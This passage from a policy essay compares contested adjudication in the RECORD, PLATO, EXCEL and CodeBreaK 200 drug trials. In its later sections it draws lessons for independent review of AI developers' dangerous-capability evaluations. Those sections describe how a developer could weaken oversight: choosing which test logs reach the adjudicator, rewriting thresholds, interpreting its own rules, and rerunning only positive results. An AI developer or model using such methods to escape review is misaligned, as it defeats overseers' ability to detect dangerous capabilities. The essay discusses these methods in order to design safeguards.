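Nancy Geller, a statistician on the panel, thought a total re-adjudication, meaning a second ruling on the same cases by a different body, was one of the few ways to "get anything out of RECORD". Twelve of the 33 panel members voted to take the drug off the market, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia RECORD Study Re-Analysis To Get FDA Committee Scrutiny*. That September, European regulators suspended sales. The FDA kept the drug available under severe restrictions and ordered GSK to pay for a re-adjudication.

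### Duke searches the files again

GSK hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute, which had also run PURSUIT's committee. Its staff searched the trial's records afresh instead of starting from the cases that the first committee had seen. Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues (2013) explain in *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* that a computer program searched the original database for any sign of a death, heart attack or stroke, including reports of side effects that had not put anyone in hospital. Coordinators then read the paper documents to catch what the program had missed.

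The search found 2,911 suspected events. After discarding duplicates and obvious false alarms, Duke's physicians ruled on 314 deaths, 1,474 suspected heart attacks and 422 suspected strokes. They followed much the same blinded procedure as PURSUIT's committee. They applied RECORD's original definitions, then a newer set the FDA was drafting.

Duke also tried to fill gaps in the files, with little success. It sent hospitals 197 requests for more information about suspected events, but only 42 produced any. Many of the research teams had disbanded, and some countries' rules barred access to the records. A search for patients who had dropped out of contact added 328 person-years of follow-up (a person-year is one patient followed for one year) to a total of 25,833.

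*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) compares the new rulings with the old ones. The table gives the number of patients on rosiglitazone, then the number in the comparison group, using the original definitions.

| Outcome | First committee | Hazard ratio | Duke | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 154 v 165 | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 181 v 188 | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
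| Cardiovascular death (including unknown causes) | 60 v 71 | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 88 v 96 | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
| Heart attack | 64 v 56 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 68 v 60 | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Stroke | 46 v 63 | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 50 v 63 | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
| Death from any cause | 136 v 157 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 139 v 160 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

Marciniak had calculated that about 15 extra heart attacks on rosiglitazone would change the result. As the heart attack row shows, Duke's search found a net four extra patients with heart attacks in each group, rosiglitazone and comparison. The newer FDA definitions added a few more events but left the comparison much the same.

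The two committees still gave different causes for 52 of the 251 deaths that both had classified, or 21%. When a patient with cancer died after a long gap in the records, the first committee tended to attribute the death to the cancer, while Duke tended to call the cause unknown. RECORD's rules counted deaths from unknown causes as cardiovascular, so the number of cardiovascular deaths rose from 131 to 184. The extra deaths were split about equally between the trial's two groups, so they hardly changed the hazard ratio.

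Duke's physicians also thought that 35% of the events, and more than half of the deaths, had too little information for a confident ruling. Excluding all the doubtful events gave a hazard ratio of 1.01 (0.79 to 1.30) for the combined endpoint, so the missing information doesn't seem to have concealed a large difference between the treatment groups, at least among recorded events.

### What the re-adjudication could not repair

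Nissen was unconvinced. He told Husten (2013), in *Report on the RECORD Trial Released*, that GSK had supplied the files and, with court cases pending, had a strong incentive to supply them in a form that would bias the outcome. BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013) reports that Marciniak, who thought GSK might have held data back, argued that the FDA itself should have sent the files to Duke. GSK had also removed the treatment names before Duke received the documents, though Duke's staff checked for any that remained.

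Neither man showed that GSK had withheld anything, but the arrangement could have been more independent. GSK paid for the work, and Mahaffey, who led it, had received research grants and consulting fees from the company. Those ties would probably disqualify him under the strict definition of independence he helped write in 2022. The chair of RECORD's original committee co-authored the published results, although nobody from that committee or from GSK took part in the new rulings.

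Even if the FDA had paid for everything and delivered the files itself, Duke's program could not have found a heart attack that an unblinded doctor had left off the form. Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledged that the number of events hospitals never reported was unknown, and that blinding their own physicians did not address other biases from the open-label design.

The FDA's reviewers mostly agreed. CardioExchange's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013) quotes one who praised Duke's work on the deaths as comprehensive but wrote that "no amount of analytical rigor" could make up for a weak design. MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data* reported that another reviewer, Preston Dunnmon, found no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the safety outcomes. Three senior officials concluded that RECORD no longer showed a worrying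 cardiovascular signal and found the death figures reassuring. This seems at least partly right, since a doctor who knows which drug a patient is taking can overlook a mild heart attack much more easily than a death.

A second advisory panel met in June 2013. Nissen accused the FDA of picking its members to whitewash the agency's record. By CardioExchange's rough count, most of the 16 members of the 2010 panel who did not return had voted to restrict or withdraw the drug. Pink Sheet's *Avandia Committee Gives Split Vote To Drug, But FDA Clear Winner* reported that the new panel was reassured that RECORD's findings were reliable but still uncertain about the drug's effect on the heart.

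On 25 November 2013 the FDA lifted the main restrictions on Avandia. CardioExchange's *FDA Removes Restrictions on Avandia* (2013) quoted Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, as saying its concern was "considerably reduced". Two years later the FDA (2015) ended the drug's remaining special safety programme. By then few doctors wanted to prescribe it. Annual US prescriptions had fallen from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012.

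The 2013 decision also released GSK from running TIDE, a double-blind trial comparing rosiglitazone with its main rival, which the FDA considered no longer necessary or feasible. That release is harder to defend on the evidence from RECORD alone. Duke's confidence interval for heart attacks still allowed for a 59% increase in risk, and Mahaffey and colleagues had written that a large double-blind trial was the definitive way to find out.

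The re-adjudication made it almost certain that the first committee's handling of its cases hadn't distorted RECORD's result. RECORD was still too small and too open to bias to show whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks.

### How PLATO's committee came to count more heart attacks than the hospitals

PLATO compared ticagrelor, AstraZeneca's new anti-clotting drug, with an older one, clopidogrel. It enrolled 18,624 patients with acute coronary syndromes in 43 countries and, unlike RECORD, was double-blind. After 12 months, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor had died of vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, against 11.7% on clopidogrel. The hazard ratio was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.92). Ticagrelor later became a standard treatment around the world.

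A blinded committee of 51 members reviewed more than 10,000 events. Doshi's (2024) investigation for The BMJ, *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, used FDA records to compare the committee's count of heart attack patients with the hospitals' count.

| Who counted | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | Fewer on ticagrelor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 504 | 548 | 44 (8%) |
| Committee | 504 | 593 | 89 (15%) |

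In PLATO, adjudication doubled the gap in heart attacks between the drugs, because the whole net increase of 45 patients was in the group on the competitor's drug. PURSUIT's committee had added hundreds of heart attacks to both groups, which made the drug being tested look less effective.

The effect on the main endpoint was also large. *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues, 2025) cites FDA reviews in which the hospitals' own reports gave a hazard ratio of 0.92 (P = 0.095). On that count, ticagrelor's benefit was not statistically significant.

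The same article describes several ways the committee could count heart attacks that no hospital had reported. The committee reviewed every patient in whom a hospital suspected an event, so it could decide that what the hospital had called angina, chest pain from a poor blood supply, was a heart attack. It also reviewed everyone who had heart surgery during the trial, whether or not the hospital suspected anything. If its members noticed signs of an unreported event, they could tell AstraZeneca or a contract research company to ask the hospital about it. If the local doctor agreed, the hospital registered the event and the committee ruled on it. Like PURSUIT, PLATO also counted heart attacks whose only sign was a rise in enzymes.

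None of this is improper, and PURSUIT's committee also looked for unreported heart attacks. But in PLATO, some requests to hospitals went through the sponsor, which also monitored most of the hospitals. Serebruany and colleagues suggest that the committee might have received thorough files on clopidogrel patients and incomplete ones on ticagrelor patients. Even honest, perfectly blinded adjudicators would then have added events mainly to the clopidogrel group.

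For that to happen, someone preparing the files would have had to know or guess which drug each patient was taking. Ticagrelor causes more bleeding and breathlessness, so guessing might sometimes have been possible, but nobody has shown that anyone acted on a guess. Some of the imbalance could also have an innocent cause, because if ticagrelor does prevent heart attacks, there will be more missed ones to find among patients on clopidogrel. But this seems unlikely to explain a net gain of 45 against zero when the committee's own final count was 593 against 504.

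### The critics and the replies

The most persistent critic of PLATO is Victor Serebruany, a platelet researcher at Johns Hopkins University who sued AstraZeneca on the US government's behalf in 2012, alleging that it had submitted false data. Marciniak, now retired from the FDA, has written papers with him since 2016. Neither man is neutral, but the BMJ's investigation confirmed Serebruany's heart attack figures and found other oddities.

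In 20 cases, the committee's members had a "major" disagreement about the cause of a death and never resolved it. Seventeen of those patients were on clopidogrel and three on ticagrelor. More patients died on clopidogrel, but the difference was far too small to explain a 17 to 3 split. The trial database still recorded a final cause for each death. In six cases that cause changed whether the death counted towards the main endpoint, and all six changes favoured ticagrelor.

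Doshi also found deaths missing from the published results, which reported 905 among all randomised patients, while an internal company report listed 983. Of the 78 missing deaths, 33 occurred after the follow-up period, and AstraZeneca learned of the other 45 after the patients had withdrawn their consent. Some hospital records also did not match the FDA's data. An investigator at a site in South East Asia was almost certain that none of its patients had died, but the FDA's data listed four deaths there, three of them among patients taking clopidogrel.

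Serebruany and colleagues later got the committee's rulings on 10,704 events by suing the FDA. Their main finding, which is less dramatic than their conclusion, was that disagreements between the hospitals and the committee were fairly balanced across all kinds of events, including bleeding, with 2,706 favouring ticagrelor and 2,535 favouring clopidogrel. Among the 1,878 events in the main endpoint, the committee overruled the hospital in 211. The researchers counted 139 of those changes as favouring ticagrelor and 72 as favouring clopidogrel.

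They put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 485 trillion. Treating each change as a coin toss gives about 1 in 200,000, and some of their confidence intervals do not contain the corresponding estimates. The imbalance is still far too big to dismiss. But they concede that they have no proof the committee was unblinded or biased, and that its rulings do not explain why fewer patients on ticagrelor died of any cause (4.5% against 5.9%).

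Another criticism concerns who checked the hospitals' data. AstraZeneca checked it in most countries. In the four where only outside companies did (Georgia, Israel, Russia and the United States), patients on ticagrelor fared worse than those on clopidogrel. AstraZeneca blamed the American result on the high aspirin doses patients take there. The trial's co-chairs, Robert Harrington and Lars Wallentin, cited an analysis by "two senior academic statisticians" that gave no reason to suspect the monitoring.

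Doshi found that this analysis had not directly compared the overall results under the two kinds of monitoring, and that its lead author, Kevin Carroll, had previously been AstraZeneca's chief statistician. Carroll replied that such a comparison "makes absolutely no sense", and that he had disposed of his financial interests in the company before submitting the paper. Carroll is partly right, because critics who choose four countries out of 43 after seeing the results can easily find a pattern. An analysis that everyone had agreed on beforehand would have been more useful to both sides.

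Harrington and Wallentin have defended PLATO in dozens of published replies, accusing their critics of cherry-picking and of disregarding basic probability. Neither they nor the adjudication committee's co-chairs, Claes Held and Kenneth Mahaffey, answered the BMJ's questions in 2024. Mahaffey had also led the re-adjudication of RECORD. AstraZeneca said it had "nothing to add" to a statement it made in 2014. The New England Journal of Medicine, which had published the trial, did not dispute that deaths were missing but doubted that correcting a 15-year-old article would affect medical practice.

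Two Swedish researchers wrote to The BMJ in January 2025 to defend the drug with evidence from routine care, under the title *Natural experimental evidence supports the real-world effectiveness of ticagrelor*. Eric Bates, a co-author of the US treatment guidelines, wants them reconsidered because later trials have not repeated PLATO's result. In one with mostly Japanese patients, 9.0% of those on ticagrelor reached the main endpoint, against 6.3% on clopidogrel. But Bates sees no reason to challenge PLATO itself. He thinks better care has since left patients with less risk for any drug to reduce. If he is right, the later trials are weak evidence on whether PLATO's committee counted correctly.

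The BMJ returned to ticagrelor in 2025 to examine smaller studies of how the drug affects platelets, which AstraZeneca had also used in its FDA application. BMJ Group's *Investigation finds evidence of serious misreporting* announced the findings. Cardiovascular Business' *New report raises questions about data that helped heart drug gain FDA* reported that published details did not match the original data and that a listed co-author denied taking part in the study. DocCheck's *Ticagrelor zu gut um wahr zu sein* reported that AstraZeneca told Serebruany it had looked into his concerns about the methods and found nothing. These findings may affect how far one trusts the company, but they are not evidence about PLATO's adjudication.

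### What the US authorities examined

The FDA knew about many of these problems before it approved ticagrelor. Its outside advisers voted 7 to 1 for approval in 2010, but the agency was worried about the poor American results and asked AstraZeneca for a fuller analysis of the aspirin explanation. It gave the new application to Marciniak, who wrote in a 47-page review in 2011 that it was the least complete he had seen and recommended rejection. The FDA's leadership overruled him that year. A senior official reasoned that the drug deserved approval whether the American results came from chance or from aspirin.

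The Department of Justice opened a civil investigation in October 2013, guided by Serebruany's lawsuit, and closed it in August 2014. A spokesperson later told Doshi that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit" for the government to join the suit. Wallentin, Harrington and colleagues wrote at the time that the closure should remove any remaining doubts about the trial's reliability.

The decision could not show that much. The department had to decide whether to pursue a company for fraud, and ten months of investigation without a case is decent evidence against a deliberate scheme. But it published no new ruling on any of the disputed heart attacks or deaths. The FDA did not set up a second committee for PLATO either, as Serebruany and colleagues point out, even though it had ordered a re-adjudication of RECORD only months before Marciniak reviewed ticagrelor.

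### Access to the files, and the power to order a second reading

Much of what happened in both disputes depended on who had access to the data. Nissen could do his 2007 analysis only because GSK had settled a lawsuit over a different drug by agreeing to post its trial results online. European regulators, who usually work from companies' summaries, accepted RECORD's 321 against 323 in 2009. Marciniak was able to find the missing referrals because the FDA had the case files. Duke then searched the underlying database and published its methods and its disagreements with the first committee, so even people who distrusted GSK could see that the count had risen by four on each side.

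GSK still did not release RECORD's patient-level data to the public. When the FDA lifted the restrictions, the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz doubted that anyone would learn the truth until GSK released all the data. His view may be too pessimistic about adjudication alone, but it helps explain why people like Nissen never accepted the outcome.

Outsiders obtained the PLATO committee's rulings only after a lawsuit and a freedom of information request, years after the drug was on the market. Serebruany and colleagues received a heavily redacted spreadsheet, without the committee's correspondence or most of the hospital records. It shows how often the committee overruled a hospital and which drug benefited, but not who was right. To find out, physicians who don't know which drug each patient received would have to reread the ECGs, enzyme results and discharge summaries, as Duke's physicians did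 for RECORD.

Access to the files was not enough to secure a second reading, however. The FDA could demand files from AstraZeneca just as it could from GSK, and the same reviewer raised concerns about both trials. The FDA ordered a second reading of RECORD and made the sponsor pay for it, but approved the drug tested in PLATO without one, despite the reviewer's objections. Finding suitable people to do a second reading of PLATO might also have been awkward, since Duke was the obvious candidate and both Harrington and Mahaffey had worked there.

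An outside adjudicator reviewing an AI developer's ruling would face the same difficulty if the developer chose which test results went into the dossier. Even an entirely independent adjudicator could miss a dangerous capability if the most worrying runs were left out. RECORD suggests giving the adjudicator the complete logs, including those from abandoned tests, and letting it search them itself. It also suggests deciding in advance who can order a re-adjudication, and preserving the evidence in case one is ordered.

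Developers can store a model and repeat a disputed test, whereas hospitals could not repeat a blood test on a RECORD patient from 2004. But if the original testers elicited the model's capabilities poorly, the logs may not show what it could have done, and an adjudicator who only rereads them will miss it too. The adjudicator would therefore need the right to run new tests.

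## The EXCEL and CodeBreaK 200 trials: disputed definitions and repeated readings

Critics of RECORD and PLATO asked whether the committees had received the right cases and files. Two other disputes were about rules, which can change a trial's result even when every reviewer is honest. In EXCEL, a trial of heart procedures, the choice between two published definitions of a heart attack determined which procedure seemed to cause more of them. In CodeBreaK 200, a cancer trial, a second reading of 13 patients' scans turned an inconclusive result into a significant one.

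EXCEL compared bypass surgery with stents for treating a narrowed left main coronary artery, one of the main vessels that supply the heart. In bypass surgery, a surgeon opens the chest and routes blood around the narrowing. A stent is a small tube that a cardiologist threads into the artery to hold it open. The trial began in 2010 and aimed to recruit 2,000 patients. Abbott, which makes stents, sponsored it, and the American cardiologist Gregg Stone led it. The main endpoint was death, stroke or heart attack within three years.

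In 2016 Stone and his colleagues reported that the two treatments were equally effective. According to the BBC's *Surgeons withdraw support for heart disease advice*, European guidelines relied largely on EXCEL in recommending either treatment for patients with less severe forms of the disease.

### Two definitions of a heart attack caused by the procedure

Both procedures can damage heart muscle and raise CK-MB, the enzyme also used in PURSUIT, so someone has to decide how large a rise counts as a heart attack. EXCEL's protocol used the same high threshold for both procedures, and a CK-MB level more than ten times the normal limit was enough by itself to count as a heart attack. The main alternative was the Third Universal Definition, which the leading European and American heart associations wrote jointly. It counts smaller rises, with different rules for stents and surgery, but also requires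 separate evidence that the heart was short of blood. Its preferred measure is troponin, a protein that also leaks from damaged heart muscle.

The investigators published counts under both definitions in 2020. The table shows heart attacks caused by the procedure. The last column compares the five-year rate of cardiovascular death in patients who had one with the rate in those who did not.

| Definition | Stents (935 patients) | Surgery (923 patients) | P value | Hazard ratio for cardiovascular death |
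|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXCEL's protocol | 34 (3.6%) | 56 (6.1%) | 0.015 | 2.18 (1.13–4.23) |
| Third Universal Definition | 37 (4.0%) | 20 (2.2%) | 0.025 | 2.87 (1.44–5.73) |

In EXCEL, surgery caused significantly more heart attacks than stents under the protocol's definition, but significantly fewer under the universal definition. Switching to the universal definition cut the surgical count by nearly two-thirds and hardly changed the stent count.

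This is probably because heart surgery releases a lot of enzyme even when nothing has gone badly wrong, so a rule based on enzymes alone counts many more surgical patients. Researchers found the same pattern when they applied several definitions to SYNTAX, an earlier trial of stents and surgery. *Impact of peri procedural myocardial infarction on outcomes after revascularization* reports rates of 5.7% with stents and 16.5% with surgery under EXCEL's type of definition, compared with 3.0% and 2.1% under the Fourth Universal Definition.

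The choice of definition probably decided EXCEL's main result too. *Beyond CABG vs. PCI* reports that after five years, patients with stents were 2.8 percentage points more likely than surgery patients to have died or had a stroke or heart attack, which was not a significant difference (confidence interval −0.9 to 6.5). Switching to the universal definition moves the gap in procedural heart attacks by about four points in favour of surgery. The main result would move by less, because some of those patients later died or had another event and would count anyway. But even half of that shift would have made surgery significantly better.

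Stone himself wrote that choosing the definition is a "make or break" decision that may determine whether a trial is positive or negative (Stone, in *How should procedure-related myocardial infarction be defined, and does it matter?*). A European trial called NOBLE avoided the problem by not counting procedural heart attacks. *Invasive Treatment of Left Main Coronary Artery Disease* reports that 28% of patients with stents reached NOBLE's main endpoint, against 19% after surgery. But NOBLE also counted repeat procedures to reopen an artery, which EXCEL's main endpoint left out, so the trials differed in more than how they counted heart attacks.

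### The surgeons withdraw their support

EXCEL's protocol listed heart attacks under the universal definition as a secondary endpoint, and its investigators had said they would publish those results alongside the results under their own definition. The 2016 article did not include them. In December 2019 the BBC's *Newsnight* reported that, in unpublished data it had seen, patients with stents had 80% more heart attacks under the universal definition.

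The lead researchers told the BBC that this was "fake information". The counts they published the next year make that hard to accept, since 4.0% is 83% higher than 2.2%. The BBC did not say that its figure covered only heart attacks caused by the procedure, so the two comparisons may not be identical, but both show a higher rate in the same group.

The BBC also reported a dispute about deaths. After five years, 13% of patients with stents had died, compared with about 10% after surgery. David Taggart, an Oxford surgeon who had worked on the trial, took his name off the article on the five-year results because he thought it gave these deaths too little prominence. The article's final paragraph said there was "no significant difference" between the treatments, which was true of the main endpoint but not of deaths from all causes.

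The European Association for Cardio-Thoracic Surgery (EACTS) withdrew its support for the recommendations on left main disease in the guidelines it had written with the European Society of Cardiology. Healio's *Societies at odds over PCI for left main disease* (2019) reported that the EACTS council voted unanimously, and that its secretary general, Domenico Pagano, said the recommendation was "unsafe" if the leaked information proved correct. EACTS later asked for an independent analysis of the individual patients' data, according to its *Statement*. The European Society of Cardiology stood by the guidelines and said they rested on more than EXCEL.

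### The investigators' defence

The EXCEL leadership (2020) replied that everyone involved, including the surgeons, had agreed the universal definition was unsuitable. They said that it applied different criteria to the two procedures and that nobody had shown it predicted patients' outcomes. They also thought it was prone to ascertainment bias, which arises when doctors are more likely to detect an event in one group than in the other.

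They added that their main definition "never changed" and that they had not tried to withhold meaningful data, according to Cardiovascular News' *EXCEL leadership refute BBC Newsnight claims in 3,500-word document*. A later review, *Mechanisms and Definitions of Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction*, gives a somewhat different history. In its account, the investigators collected data for both definitions, then chose the one from SCAI, an American society of cardiologists who implant stents, after SCAI released it.

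SCAI defended the choice, arguing that its definition leaves out heart attacks too small to matter and rests on the best evidence about later deaths. But The Hospitalist's *Is the tide turning on the 'grubby' affair of EXCEL* reported that Stone co-wrote the paper that set out SCAI's definition, so SCAI's support for the trial's definition was not very independent.

The investigators said they left out the universal-definition results because troponin tests had been optional and only about half the patients had them. They had tried using troponin for some patients and CK-MB for the rest, but considered this unsound because the two tests differ in sensitivity. Taggart (2020), in *Response by David Taggart to the EXCEL Statement*, called this argument "specious" because, under the universal definition, CK-MB is the best alternative when troponin is not available. The investigators later used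 both CK-MB alone and the mixture of tests in a 2020 substudy, according to the review *Revascularization strategies in Non-ST segment elevation myocardial infarction*. They could have published the same analysis in 2016 with a warning about its limits.

They had a better argument about which heart attacks mattered. Heart attacks under the protocol's definition were followed by a similar increase in cardiovascular deaths after either procedure, as they should be if the definition is used to compare the two. Under the universal definition, a heart attack after surgery was associated with about 12 times the risk of cardiovascular death (confidence interval 4.84 to 29.47), but one after stenting was not associated with a detectable change in risk (hazard ratio 1.14, confidence interval 0.35 to 3.67).

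But those figures also help the surgeons' case. The 20 surgical heart attacks that met the universal definition were evidently very serious, so many of the others that the protocol counted may have been much milder. In the SYNTAX data, heart attacks were more strongly associated with death when the definition required lasting ECG changes than when it relied on enzymes alone. Both trials had too few events to settle the matter.

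A reasonable cardiologist could have chosen either definition before the trial began, but the choice was worth a great deal to Abbott. According to the BBC, about half the investigators had declared personal fees from stent makers. Stone had declared fees from or shares in 20 private medical companies, several of which made tools for implanting stents. The rules allowed all of this. The critics also had an interest, since EACTS represents the surgeons who perform bypasses. Each professional body preferred the definition that favoured its own members' procedure.

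### How blinded central reading of scans works

CodeBreaK 200 compared sotorasib, a pill made by the American company Amgen for lung cancers with a particular mutation in the KRAS gene, with docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug that patients receive by drip every three weeks. In 2021 the FDA had granted sotorasib accelerated approval, which is provisional, after tumours shrank in 36% of patients in a trial without a comparison group. Amgen then had to confirm the benefit in a randomised trial, CodeBreaK 200, which enrolled 345 patients at 148 centres. The trial was open-label because the two drugs differ so much in how patients take them and in their side effects.

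The main endpoint was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies. Doctors compare scans to decide whether a cancer has got worse, but radiologists often disagree about what the scans show, and the same radiologist may read a scan differently on another day. Local doctors in an open-label trial may also favour the new drug without meaning to.

Blinded central reading is meant to prevent that bias. In CodeBreaK 200, patients had scans every six weeks for most of the first year and every nine weeks after that. The local doctor read each scan and decided on treatment. The hospital also sent the scan to an imaging company, whose radiologists read it without knowing which drug the patient was taking. They followed standard criteria for measuring tumours and an imaging charter, which serves the same purpose as the charter of a clinical events committee. Only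 the company's readings counted towards the main endpoint.

Central readers receive scans whether or not the local doctor has noticed anything, which avoids some of RECORD's problem with unreported events. But local doctors can still affect the evidence. If a doctor thinks the cancer has grown and switches the patient to another drug, later scans no longer show how well the original drug worked. Statisticians then "censor" the patient, meaning they count the time up to the last usable scan but record no progression.

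In February 2021 Amgen changed the protocol so that patients whose cancer grew on docetaxel could switch to sotorasib. To prevent premature switches, another blinded radiologist at the same imaging company would give the local doctor a second opinion within three working days. This opinion was used to decide on treatment and played no part in the official result.

### The 13 patients whose scans Amgen's query reopened

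Amgen noticed that 51 patients had been censored for starting a new cancer treatment, more than it expected. For 23 of them, the second-opinion radiologist had agreed that the cancer had grown, but the official readers had not recorded it. Amgen told the imaging company, which reviewed the 23 cases and found unexpected disagreement in 13. Some scans were borderline, and in others the official reader might not have fully followed the rules. According to the FDA's briefing for its advisers (2023), the imaging company's radiologists reread the scans of those 13 patients and changed their reading to progression for 11.

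All 23 patients were in the docetaxel group. The FDA thought this resulted from how Amgen had selected them, and that seems right. Docetaxel patients needed a second opinion before they could switch to sotorasib, so a search for patients who had both a second opinion and a new treatment would find them, even if nobody was deliberately looking for errors that hurt sotorasib. But every correction made docetaxel look worse, and nobody had searched the sotorasib group for similar errors.

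*Sotorasib for KRAS G12C Mutated Locally Advanced or Metastatic Nonsquamous Non-Small Cell* (2023), by the FDA reviewers Puthiamadathil, Song and Vellanki, showed the committee how the result had changed. A hazard ratio below 1 favours sotorasib.

| Reading | Who prompted it | Hazard ratio for progression or death | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned interim analysis | The protocol | 0.80 (0.60–1.08) | 0.08 |
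| Interim analysis after the selective rereading | Amgen, by querying the mismatch | 0.70 (0.52–0.93) | 0.009 |
| Final analysis, after a rereading of every scan | The FDA | 0.66 (0.51–0.86) | 0.002 |

Their slides attribute the second result to 12 extra events, while the briefing lists 11 changed patients. With either count, a change affecting about 3% of the trial's patients made the result significant.

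In April 2022 Amgen took the revised interim result to the FDA and asked whether it could apply for approval on that basis. At a meeting on 5 May the FDA advised against it and recommended rereading every scan in the trial. Radiologists who had taken no part in the first readings did this. The final hazard ratio was slightly more favourable to sotorasib than the one Amgen had presented. The final analysis also included later scans and more events, so the table cannot show how much of this last change came from the new readers.

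Amgen and the FDA both corrected their accounts of the episode before the advisers met. Amgen had originally written that the imaging company discovered the mismatch, but Amgen (2023) acknowledged that its own staff had found it while forecasting when the trial would have enough events to analyse. The FDA (2023) changed "violation" of the protocol and charter to "potential violation". It also removed a statement that the trial's data monitoring committee had recommended the full rereading, so in the corrected account only the FDA had recommended it.

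The two sides still disagreed about whether Amgen had broken the charter, which stated that the imaging company's assessments were "not subject to input from" Amgen. The FDA argued that Amgen had used the second opinions to audit the official readings, which was not their purpose. Amgen had influenced which conclusions the radiologists reconsidered, though it had not told them what to conclude.

### Amgen's reply and the committee's vote

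Amgen maintained that it had followed the protocol and the charter throughout. Its *ODAC Meeting Briefing Document* (2023) described the 13 rereadings as part of a quality review that the charter allowed. Its presentation to the committee, *Sotorasib for the Treatment of Adult Patients with KRAS p.G12C-mutated Locally Advanced* (2023), acknowledged the concern that this review had selectively affected the docetaxel group, but pointed out that the final result did not depend on any of the original readings. The local doctors' assessments gave almost the same hazard ratio, 0.65.

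A new team read everything and still found that sotorasib did better, which is a good answer to the narrow complaint about the 13 patients. The agreement with the local doctors is weaker support, because those doctors knew which drug each patient was taking.

The FDA also had doubts that rereading the scans could not settle. Of the 174 patients assigned to docetaxel, 23 never took it, compared with two of the 171 assigned to sotorasib. Another 19 docetaxel patients switched to sotorasib before the central readers found any progression. Those 19 survived longer than patients who switched after the central readers confirmed progression, so censoring them may have removed some of the healthier people from the docetaxel group. The FDA calculated that the result would no longer be statistically significant if the patients who dropped out or switched early had at least a 50% lower risk of progression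 than the rest.

Amgen ran 20,000 simulations that assigned the 23 untreated patients results drawn from docetaxel patients who had gone at least six weeks without progression. Sotorasib's advantage remained significant in 99.1% of the simulations. The FDA and Amgen made different assumptions about patients whose outcomes nobody knew, and neither could show that its assumptions were correct.

The benefit was also small. The median time to progression or death was 5.6 months on sotorasib and 4.5 months on docetaxel, a difference of about five weeks, which is shorter than the six weeks between scans. An FDA analysis that allowed for this interval reduced the difference to about five days, although the hazard ratio changed little. Patients on sotorasib did not live longer than those on docetaxel.

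On 5 October 2023 the FDA asked its advisers whether they could reliably interpret the trial's main endpoint. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) record ten votes of no and two of yes. Those who voted no cited the early dropouts, the early switches and local assessments that favoured sotorasib, and they questioned the conduct of the central reading and the trial's overall integrity. The minutes do not show how much the rereading affected the vote. The two who voted yes said the trial had met its endpoint in the analysis that counted every patient in their assigned group.

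The FDA told the committee it was not proposing to take sotorasib off the market, as Citeline's *US FDA In No Hurry To Withdraw Amgen's Lumakras* reported. That December, Amgen announced that the FDA had refused full approval, left the accelerated approval in place, and required another confirmatory trial.

### Rules for definitions and repeat readings

Trials usually fix their definitions in advance to guard against convenient ones. EXCEL's investigators maintained that they had done this, but the definition still gave the sponsor's product a large advantage. An AI developer that writes its own capability threshold has the same advantage, even if an independent adjudicator makes the ruling. It can also rewrite the threshold later, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

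The adjudicator's charter should therefore make someone other than the developer the owner of the definition. The developer could propose wording, since it knows a lot about what its models can do, but the owner would have to approve it. Any change would apply only to models the developer had not yet begun to test. The owner would also decide what ambiguous wording means, which OpenAI decided for itself for GPT-5.3-Codex.

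When experts seriously disagree about a definition, the adjudicator should rule under both versions and publish both rulings. For example, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for automated AI research, and an adjudicator could apply both to the same dossier with little extra work. The charter would have to specify in advance which ruling triggers safeguards. Otherwise, the developer could choose the one it preferred. Publishing results under both definitions would not have ended the argument over EXCEL, but the doctors writing the guidelines would have known in 2018 how much depended on the definition. Nick Freemantle, who worked on the guidelines, told the BBC that the leaked data would have stopped him from accepting stents and surgery as interchangeable.

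The rules on repeat readings should let the developer report mistakes. Amgen seems to have found real ones, and a sponsor often has the strongest reason to look. But a sponsor is more likely to look when a result disappoints it. In the FDA's chronology, Amgen's query came after an interim result that was not significant, whereas Amgen says it found the mistakes while doing routine forecasting. A better rule would let anyone report a suspected error but have the adjudicator decide whether to do a new reading. The adjudicator would record who asked and why, and would publish the original result next to the revised one, so that outsiders could see the change from 0.80 to 0.70.

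A new reading also has to treat all cases alike. Suppose a test detects a dangerous capability in 70% of runs on a model that has it. The developer asks for a second run whenever the first is positive, nobody asks for one after a negative result, and the second result replaces the first. If the runs are independent, the test now detects the capability only 49% of the time, because both runs have to be positive. Each request might look reasonable, since a positive result can always be due to a faulty test environment or a scoring mistake.

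If a developer reports a flaw in one test, the adjudicator should check for it in every test where it could have occurred, including those that showed no danger. New reviewers should do this without knowing the earlier results, much as new radiologists reread all of CodeBreaK 200's scans. If repeating everything would cost too much, the adjudicator could recheck the challenged results and a random sample of the others. PURSUIT's panel did something similar when it checked a tenth of the cases on which the first two physicians had agreed.

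## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex: a developer interprets its own rule

When Amgen and the FDA disagreed about what the CodeBreaK 200 charter allowed, a panel of outside advisers heard both sides in public. In February 2026 OpenAI and its critics had a similar disagreement about a line in the *Preparedness Framework*, but nobody outside the company had the job of settling it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software with little supervision, on 5 February. It treated the model's hacking capability as High, which it had not done for any earlier release. Critics accepted that ruling but objected that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards they thought it required.

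### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

A model is High for hacking if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter to attackers.

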